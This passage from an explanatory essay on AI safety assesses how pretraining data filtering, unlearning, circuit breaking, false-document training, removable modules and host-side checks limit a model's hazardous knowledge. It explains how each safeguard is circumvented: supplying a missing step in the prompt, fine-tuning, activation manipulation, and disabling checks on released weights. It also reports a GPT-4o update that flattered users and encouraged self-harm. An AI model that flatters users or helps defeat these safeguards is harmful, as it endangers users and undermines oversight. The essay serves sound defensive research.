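On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the possible gain by removing about a quarter of the supporting facts. But a cut may remove only one fact from a path, and a user can supply that fact. Removing every supporting fact would force the user to supply the whole path, but the last column suggests that it would also change more of the model's answers about nearby facts. Gemma's 39% overstates this effect, because two of the five methods damaged the model so badly that none of those answers stayed the same. Qwen's fall from 79% to 67% is a better estimate.

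These figures are weak evidence of what a filter would achieve by deleting the same facts. On Qwen, unlearning only the targets gave a path score of 0.76. Some targets may have supported one another, but the training probably also damaged supporting facts that it was not meant to remove. Unlearning only the targets with a lighter kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights, gave a score of 0.11 or less. Deleting a page about one fact would not damage a model's knowledge of other facts in this way.

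The method also needs a trained model to query, but a developer has to choose what to filter before training. The developer could use an earlier, unfiltered model to find which links to remove. The search took about 80 seconds per target on Qwen, so it doesn't need much computation.

Incomplete maps are a bigger problem. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 supporting paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference network built from the books, and it found none for 7% of the targets. Effectiveness also fell as the list of targets grew, with the average path score on Qwen dropping from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may cover the additional targets less well. A hazardous field would have far more than 200 facts, and no small set of books like these seven novels would contain them all.

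The model's confidence is also a poor measure of how much users would lose if a fact were removed. Relying on it tends to select obscure facts for removal, which has one advantage, since users will find those harder to look up. But an obscure fact can be essential to the few specialists who need it.

### What makes a link worth removing

An ideal link would meet five conditions:

1. Every path to the result needs it.
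2. A user would find it hard to get elsewhere.
3. Nobody can explain it in a short text.
4. The model can't infer it from the remaining data.
5. Few harmless uses depend on it.

Three pieces of knowledge about the Tarrow show how rarely these occur together. Suppose the owner has to make the new locking pin by hand unless a dealer sells one.

| | Opening the case | Turning the wheel back three teeth | Shaping a new pin by hand |
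|---|---|---|---|
| Every path needs it | Yes | Yes | No, some dealers sell pins |
| Hard to find elsewhere | No | Yes | Partly |
| Too long for a short text | No | No | Yes |
| Hard to infer | No | Yes, if the notes about the wheel are gone | Partly, from general metalwork |
| Few harmless uses | No | Yes | No |

Steps that every path needs tend to be basic, and basic knowledge has the most harmless uses. Every Tarrow repair starts with opening the case, but so does the repair of any other clock. Removing a detail that matters only to the Tarrow loses little other useful knowledge, but someone may find a way to do the repair without it, for example by cutting the old pin out.

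The third and fourth conditions are also hard to meet together. Arbitrary details are the hardest to infer, but they are usually short. A skilled procedure may take many pages to explain, but most of it rests on general principles that a model can learn from related subjects.

The drawback of choosing a rarely mentioned fact is that a model might not have learned it even without a filter. In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers removed the text supporting certain facts from two fairly small training sets and compared the resulting models with unfiltered ones. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.7 points for one training set and 3.2 for the other. Of 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, the unfiltered model knew only 261 that the filtered model did not. But the unfiltered Wikipedia model scored only 13.4% on the whole test, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. A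 more capable model would probably have learned more of these facts, so filtering them out would matter more.

Since no single link is likely to meet all five conditions, a developer could remove two links from the same path that meet different conditions. An owner who needed both the number of teeth and the method of shaping a pin could copy the first from a forum post but not the second. The supply count would be 2, and the two facts would be unlikely to appear on the same page. But everyone else who makes pins by hand would lose the model's help.

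Choosing which link to remove for a real hazard requires a map of the ways to reach it. That map would be dangerous, because anyone who saw which links were removed would know exactly which facts to look for. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the list of removed links private, but then outsiders can't check whether they chose well.

### Working out a fact from scattered hints

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because a removed fact can leave traces in thousands of documents that never mention it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can combine such traces during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. No document named it, and the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added errors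 to the distances.

When the researchers asked which city the label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people commonly eat in City 50337, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%. The prompts contained no distances, and the models did not write out their reasoning.

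GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning, again without written reasoning. Prompting usually works better than fine-tuning for a single fact, but here each document was a weak clue, and fine-tuning could combine thousands of them.

The experiment made the inference easier than it would be from a filtered training set. Each hidden place had 5,045 documents in much the same format, all about distances. The five places were also among the best-known cities in the world, so the model only had to match a label to a city it already knew. A model inferring a missing step in a procedure wouldn't have a similar set of well-known candidates to choose from.

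Another of the experiments is more worrying because it suggests that a model can infer arbitrary details. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, and the model could often state the function afterwards, even with an unusual constant such as x + 883. Suppose hundreds of workshop logs record the position of the Tarrow's strike wheel before and after a repair, and none describes step 2. The positions always differ by three teeth, so a model could learn that number from the logs. Removing an arbitrary fact is therefore enough only if the filter also removes the records of its effects.

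The results were unreliable on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about real hazards. That may no longer be true, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both took. Later research found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts stated in earlier training to draw conclusions about later examples. All of these experiments used fine-tuning on specially made data.

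Marosi and Antal come closer to real filtering because they withheld material while training models from scratch. Their chess models that trained only on games without checks still learned a lot about answering a check. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

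Ordinary games had taught these models which replies to check were good, but not the rule that they had to deal with the check. In a related experiment, replies to check stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. That model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

This suggests removing knowledge that doesn't follow from related knowledge. Marosi and Antal tested this by teaching some models the true rule about check and others a scrambled version, which mapped each correct move to a fixed but unrelated one. Models trained from scratch took about equally long to learn either rule. But models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training text to learn the scrambled rule as the true one. An arbitrary link is therefore harder to infer and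 slower to restore by fine-tuning, although a user who can type it into the prompt avoids both difficulties.

In the chess experiments, the gap left by filtering widened as models improved, because direct training on replies to check helped better models more than the rest of the data did. But these were small models that answered immediately. A reasoning model could search what it has learned for premises and write out the deduction, as with the two notes about the Tarrow. Developers could check for this by giving a strong model the facts that would remain after filtering and asking it to derive the missing one, much as Wei and colleagues did with unlearned models.

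### Whether a filter can cut so precisely

The five conditions are written as if a developer could remove a link and nothing else, but real filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Whether this matters depends partly on who needs the lost knowledge.

Supporters of filtering argue that few legitimate users may need what it removes. If specialised knowledge of a hazardous field benefits a small group of scientists, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public, a developer can give nearly everyone a model that covers the subject up to about the start of a doctorate. Registered specialists would use a second version, trained further on the removed documents. For an open-weight release, the developer would publish only the first version. On this view, the filter doesn't need to be very precise, because the people affected by its mistakes can use the second version.

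The main objection is that a narrow filter leaves too much dangerous ability in place, and a broad one removes too much biology and chemistry. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that harmful and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword lists nor removing whole topics can separate them. The paper is promoting a rival method, which marks hazardous sentences in the training data instead of deleting them. But Rathi and Radford, who favour filtering, also say that it is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. They still consider it the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

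O'Brien and colleagues note that adding stages to a filter can improve its precision. Their filtered models lost little general knowledge, but school and college exams can't show what a working biologist would lose. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a more informative test, in which researchers removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then measured its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science separately from its knowledge of subjects such as history. A test for a particular link would also have to check the harmless tasks that depend on that link.

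Some loss of harmless knowledge may be unavoidable. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning chains of two and three facts, reports that accuracy on neighbouring facts naturally falls when their meaning is entangled with the target's. Filtering avoids the side effects of changing a trained model, but it can't remove a premise of the hazardous result and also keep the harmless sentence that states it.

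Even with better classifiers, developers would have to weigh harm to science against the number of facts a user must supply. A filter precise enough to remove only one fact from each path would do the least harm to science, but a user could undo it by supplying that fact in one sentence. A broad filter removes several facts from each path, which leaves more for both users and scientists to find. Developers who can serve those scientists with a separate model can use the broad filter. Those who want one model for everybody will be tempted by the precise one, which stops working once the missing fact gets out.

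## Safeguards that still act once the step is supplied

Filtering limits what a model can recall, but it has no effect on a sentence a user types into the prompt. Once a user can supply the missing fact, a developer needs a safeguard that changes how the model processes text about the topic, or one that lets somebody check what users type.

### How circuit breaking works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token and passes it to the next layer. In the *Deep Ignorance* models, each activation has 4,096 numbers. An activation can be pictured as an arrow, and during pretraining the later layers learn to get information from its direction. Circuit breaking turns the arrows for a chosen topic so that the later layers can no longer get that information from them.

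O'Brien and colleagues applied it to finished models in four steps:

1. They took one set of texts on the topic they wanted to suppress and another set of harmless texts.
2. They attached adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, at six of the model's 32 layers.
3. They compared the activations that each text produced with and without the adapters.
4. They trained the adapters to leave the activations for harmless texts unchanged and to turn those for the suppressed topic at right angles to their old direction.

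The cosine of the angle between two activations shows how far one has turned from the other:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the activation before circuit breaking and b is the activation after it. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, the two-number activations (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. A later layer that measures how far b extends in the direction of a gets zero.

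*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the method, compares it with a milder alternative that monitors the activations for signs of harmful content, without changing them, and stops the answer if any appear. Someone running their own copy of a model can leave out the monitor because it is separate software, whereas circuit breaking redirects the activations through the model's weights.

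### Blocking an answer that is in the prompt

Text in the prompt passes through the layers that circuit breaking alters. The filtered models had done well on the open-book test, but after O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the models mostly failed to answer correctly, even with the answer in the prompt.

The open-book test is better evidence for circuit breaking than it was against filtering. A model that can't use the supplied text at all can't combine that step with others, while a model that can read the step may still be unable to combine it with them.

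Circuit breaking alone lowered multiple-choice scores further than filtering did, but filtering still did better on the cloze test. Models with both resisted coaxing with sample questions and manipulation of their internal activity better than models with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a variant called latent adversarial training. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a change to the model's activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the model is then trained to resist it. This performed about as well as plain circuit breaking overall, though it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

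None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text weakens circuit breaking.

Circuit breaking also blocks a whole topic rather than a single fact. To block step 2 of the Tarrow repair, a developer would train the adapters on texts about striking mechanisms. A clockmaker who pasted in a page about some other clock and asked for a translation might then get nonsense. The Tarrow's owner can also get around the block by accident. An owner who already knows about the three teeth can turn the wheel without mentioning it and ask only how to fit a pin, which is an ordinary repair question that the developer wanted the model to answer.

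### When the same effect counts as a fault

Other researchers consider a model broken if it can't use text in its prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning for content that is harmless but protected, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a person's income. The law or the developer's policy may require the model to forget this content. But if that person later pastes in their income record and asks for help with a tax form, the model should be able to use it.

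Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on biographies of invented authors from a standard test set, then made it unlearn 5% of them. They asked about the forgotten authors twice, once without help and once with the answer in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made Gemma-2B-IT, a small open-weight model, worse at using the supplied answer, by between 15.5% and 100%. In one example, the prompt stated that a writer had grown up in Karachi. After one method, the model answered that she had grown up in Tokyo. After RMU, which works much like circuit breaking, it produced meaningless syllables.

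Most unlearning methods train towards two goals, which are to do badly on the forgotten facts and to do well on everything else. Neither goal covers a forgotten fact that comes back in the prompt, so the damage spreads there too. Peng and colleagues added a third term:

J = −λ₁ × (loss on forgotten facts) + λ₂ × (loss on retained facts) + λ₃ × C

Training makes J as small as possible, and the three λs set how much each term matters. C compares the unlearned model with the original when both have the forgotten fact in the prompt. It is the average, over all the forgotten facts, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

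KL = Σ p(new) × ln( p(new) / p(original) )

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two, and the original model gives "Karachi" a probability of 90% while the unlearned model gives it 10%. The divergence is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. It is zero when the two models agree. The extra term therefore moves the unlearned model back towards the original's behaviour, but only when the prompt contains the fact.

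The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. NPO trains a model to avoid the answers it used to give, and UNDIAL trains it towards adjusted answers.

| Method | Fact in the prompt, ordinary version | Fact in the prompt, with the extra term | No fact in the prompt, ordinary version | No fact in the prompt, with the extra term |
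|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| UNDIAL | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The result was most striking for RMU, where the repaired model still couldn't recall the authors but could answer questions about them almost perfectly when given the facts. The repaired NPO model also remembered slightly more of what it was meant to forget. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that developers balance forgetting against the use of supplied facts according to how they plan to use the model. The improvement persisted, with lower scores, when the fact sat in a long, noisy paragraph or beside contradictory statements.

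So O'Brien and colleagues considered this behaviour a success, while Peng and colleagues considered it a defect. No training objective can satisfy both on the same text, because it would have to reward and penalise the model for using the same information. Which group is right depends on where the harm comes from.

Restoring a model's ability to use supplied text makes sense for private records, where the harm is disclosure. The model must not tell a stranger someone's income, but a person who pastes in their own payslip already knows what it says. Blocking the use of supplied text makes sense for a hazardous procedure, because the harm comes from what the user can do with all the steps. A user who supplies one step still lacks the others, and the model's help in joining them may be what the developer wants to prevent.

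Peng and colleagues want a model that has unlearned some material to be unable to recall it but still able to read it when given it. A filtered model already behaves this way, which makes filtering a natural choice for private or copyrighted text when the developer knows before training what to leave out.

Dual-use science falls between the two cases. A vaccine researcher who pastes in a paper has as good a claim to the model's help as the person with the payslip, but someone with worse intentions may paste in the same text. Safeguards built into the weights can't distinguish between these users. A host can at least try to, by checking who its users are, but a developer who publishes the weights has to choose one behaviour for everybody.

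### Training on false documents

A developer might also try to fill the gap with false information. Models have trouble using a supplied fact that contradicts one they have learned, so a model that firmly believed the Tarrow's wheel should turn five teeth forwards might fail to use the owner's correction. O'Brien and colleagues had a related aim. They added false biology documents to the last stage of training to slow relearning by fine-tuning. In an earlier, smaller demonstration, Anthropic's alignment team changed models' beliefs with invented documents.

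O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their 24,453 proxy documents in two ways. For the weak version, Claude introduced errors that a non-expert would not notice. For the strong version, it changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in ideas from high-school cell biology.

The false documents seemed to slow relearning a little on multiple-choice questions. They did not improve on filtering alone on the other measures, and O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence of a benefit.

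The documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by helping them guess, but O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the documents were flawed because Claude rewrote each one separately, without a plan for what the whole collection should claim. If the Tarrow's wheel turns five teeth in one false manual, turns two in another and is missing from a third, a model trained on all three has no single wrong answer to learn. A better attempt would fit every document to one consistent false account.

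Even if training a model on a false account works, the model will confidently give wrong instructions, including to people with harmless reasons for asking. A filtered model that lacks the fact may say so or guess. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression during pretraining is therefore a better way to slow relearning in this respect, because it makes the true text less likely without teaching the model a chosen falsehood.

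### Keeping a topic in removable parts of the model

A developer could train a separate, fuller model for specialists, but with several sensitive topics and several groups of users, this soon requires more training runs than the developer can afford. Some researchers instead train one model so that knowledge of a topic collects in a few marked parameters, which the developer can later remove.

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a version called selective gradient masking. The researchers reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the MLP. A gradient is the instruction, computed after each batch of text, for how to adjust each weight. The treatment depended on the label of the text:

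- On text labelled as biology, the model ran normally, but the researchers set the gradients for all the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved part learned.
- On text labelled as safe, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model practised working without it.
- On unlabelled text, the whole model trained as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero afterwards produced the restricted model. Trusted users could be given the complete model, with those weights intact.

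The method tolerates labelling mistakes well. With ordinary filtering, the model learns from any document the filter misses. With this method, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, missed documents on the topic mostly adjust that part too. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model would acquire from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

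*Beyond Data Filtering* reports on a method for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the unfiltered model's level. Strictly filtered training data led to the same result, but after RMU, relearning took only 13 million tokens. The paper's method made training 5% to 6% less efficient. However, the model had only 254 million parameters, too few for useful tests of dangerous knowledge, so the researchers judged it by how well it predicted text.

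Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. They gave each layer a large shared MLP and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The output of a layer's MLPs is

output = shared(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

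where x is the input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the shared part and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, and the shared part does so only some of the time. On general text a random module is occasionally switched on, so that the shared part gets used to working with or without it.

Four switches allow 16 combinations, so a host could give a virologist one combination of topics, a security company another, and the public none of the four topics. At 800 million parameters, the switched models closely matched separately filtered ones, both on the topics they kept and on those they lost. Roland and colleagues produced five such models from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. They also tried a design that needs less compute, in which a filtered model gets a separate adapter for each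 topic. It worked about as well with one adapter switched on, but worse with several.

When only half the training text had labels, their model predicted text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Both figures overstate what the models still know about the removed topics, because much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is general skill with English and scientific prose. The gap on removed topics widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

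Some uncertainties matter more for real products. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Where a hazardous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them. Roland and colleagues also used only about half a million tokens per topic in their fine-tuning tests, which they describe as a limited adversary.

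For a user who has the missing step, a model with its module removed is much like a filtered one. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the paper's restricted model would probably be as susceptible as a filtered model to information supplied in the prompt. Removable parameters make it easier to control who gets the stored knowledge, but a developer who also wants to block supplied text needs another safeguard.

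### What a host can check

The host of a closed model can inspect the text the model receives and the answer it produces. Filtering the training data makes the input check more useful. An unfiltered model may have learned the missing step in training, so a user can get it with an innocent-looking question. With a filtered model, the step has to come from the prompt or a search, where the host can see it.

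A check on the input helps only if the step looks suspicious. "Three teeth backwards" doesn't, and neither do the two collectors' notes from which a model could work it out. A check on the output is more likely to catch the problem because it can examine the finished instructions. If an owner turns the wheel unaided and asks the model about pins, neither check will find anything. O'Brien and colleagues expect input checks to block many attacks but not all, so they argue that filtering training data is worthwhile for closed models too.

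Hosts that sell fine-tuning can review the training examples, refuse a request and test the new model before handing it over. The test may be more informative than the review when the missing fact looks harmless on its own. Review is still necessary, because several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite undermined a model's safeguards through this kind of service.

A host can also verify who its customers are and withdraw a model if problems emerge. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after people found that an April update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading the model's weights more than three million times a month.

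### A database for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues propose a restricted database for closed models, which would turn a filtered model's ability to use information it reads but wasn't trained on into an advantage. The public and a vetted biologist would use the same weights, but the search tool would be allowed to fetch material from the database only for the biologist.

A document library has practical advantages over a second model. The host can grant access to one collection and not another, record which documents each person's questions retrieved, and end access immediately. It can also add new papers without any training. Someone who stole the weights would get the filtered model without the library. By contrast, a stolen copy of Roland and colleagues' full model would include the modules, and switching one on restores performance on its topic to the normal level.

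However, the database can't easily make up for missing background. A specialist's question often needs more than any single page contains, and a module that learned virology during pretraining should do better on such questions. *Beyond Data Filtering* also cites evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining may be less effective than including it from the start. A host could give its most trusted users both the module and the database.

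Circuit breaking would stop the biologist's model from processing the documents the host had unlocked. But the adapters that produce it are separate from the original weights until a developer merges them, so a host could keep them on for the public and take them off for trusted users like the biologist. Only the trusted users' model could then use a supplied step.

Most of this depends on the host's control of the computer that runs the model.

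| Safeguard | Can it stop the use of a supplied step? | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No | Stays, until someone retrains the field |
| Removed modules | No | Stay removed, if the developer deletes them before release |
| Circuit breaking | Yes, in the open-book test | Stays at first, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Input and output checks | Sometimes | Users can switch them off |
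| Review of fine-tuning | Only for steps supplied that way | Gone |
| Restricted database | No, but it controls one source of such steps | Can stay private, but users can attach other sources |
| Customer checks and withdrawal | Sometimes | Gone |

Casper and colleagues say that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable the checks on inputs and outputs, even when the developer ships those checks with the model. They also discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights later, if at all. During the hosted stage, the developer could see which missing steps users supply and how far the model gets with them, and could still change the filter or keep the weights private.
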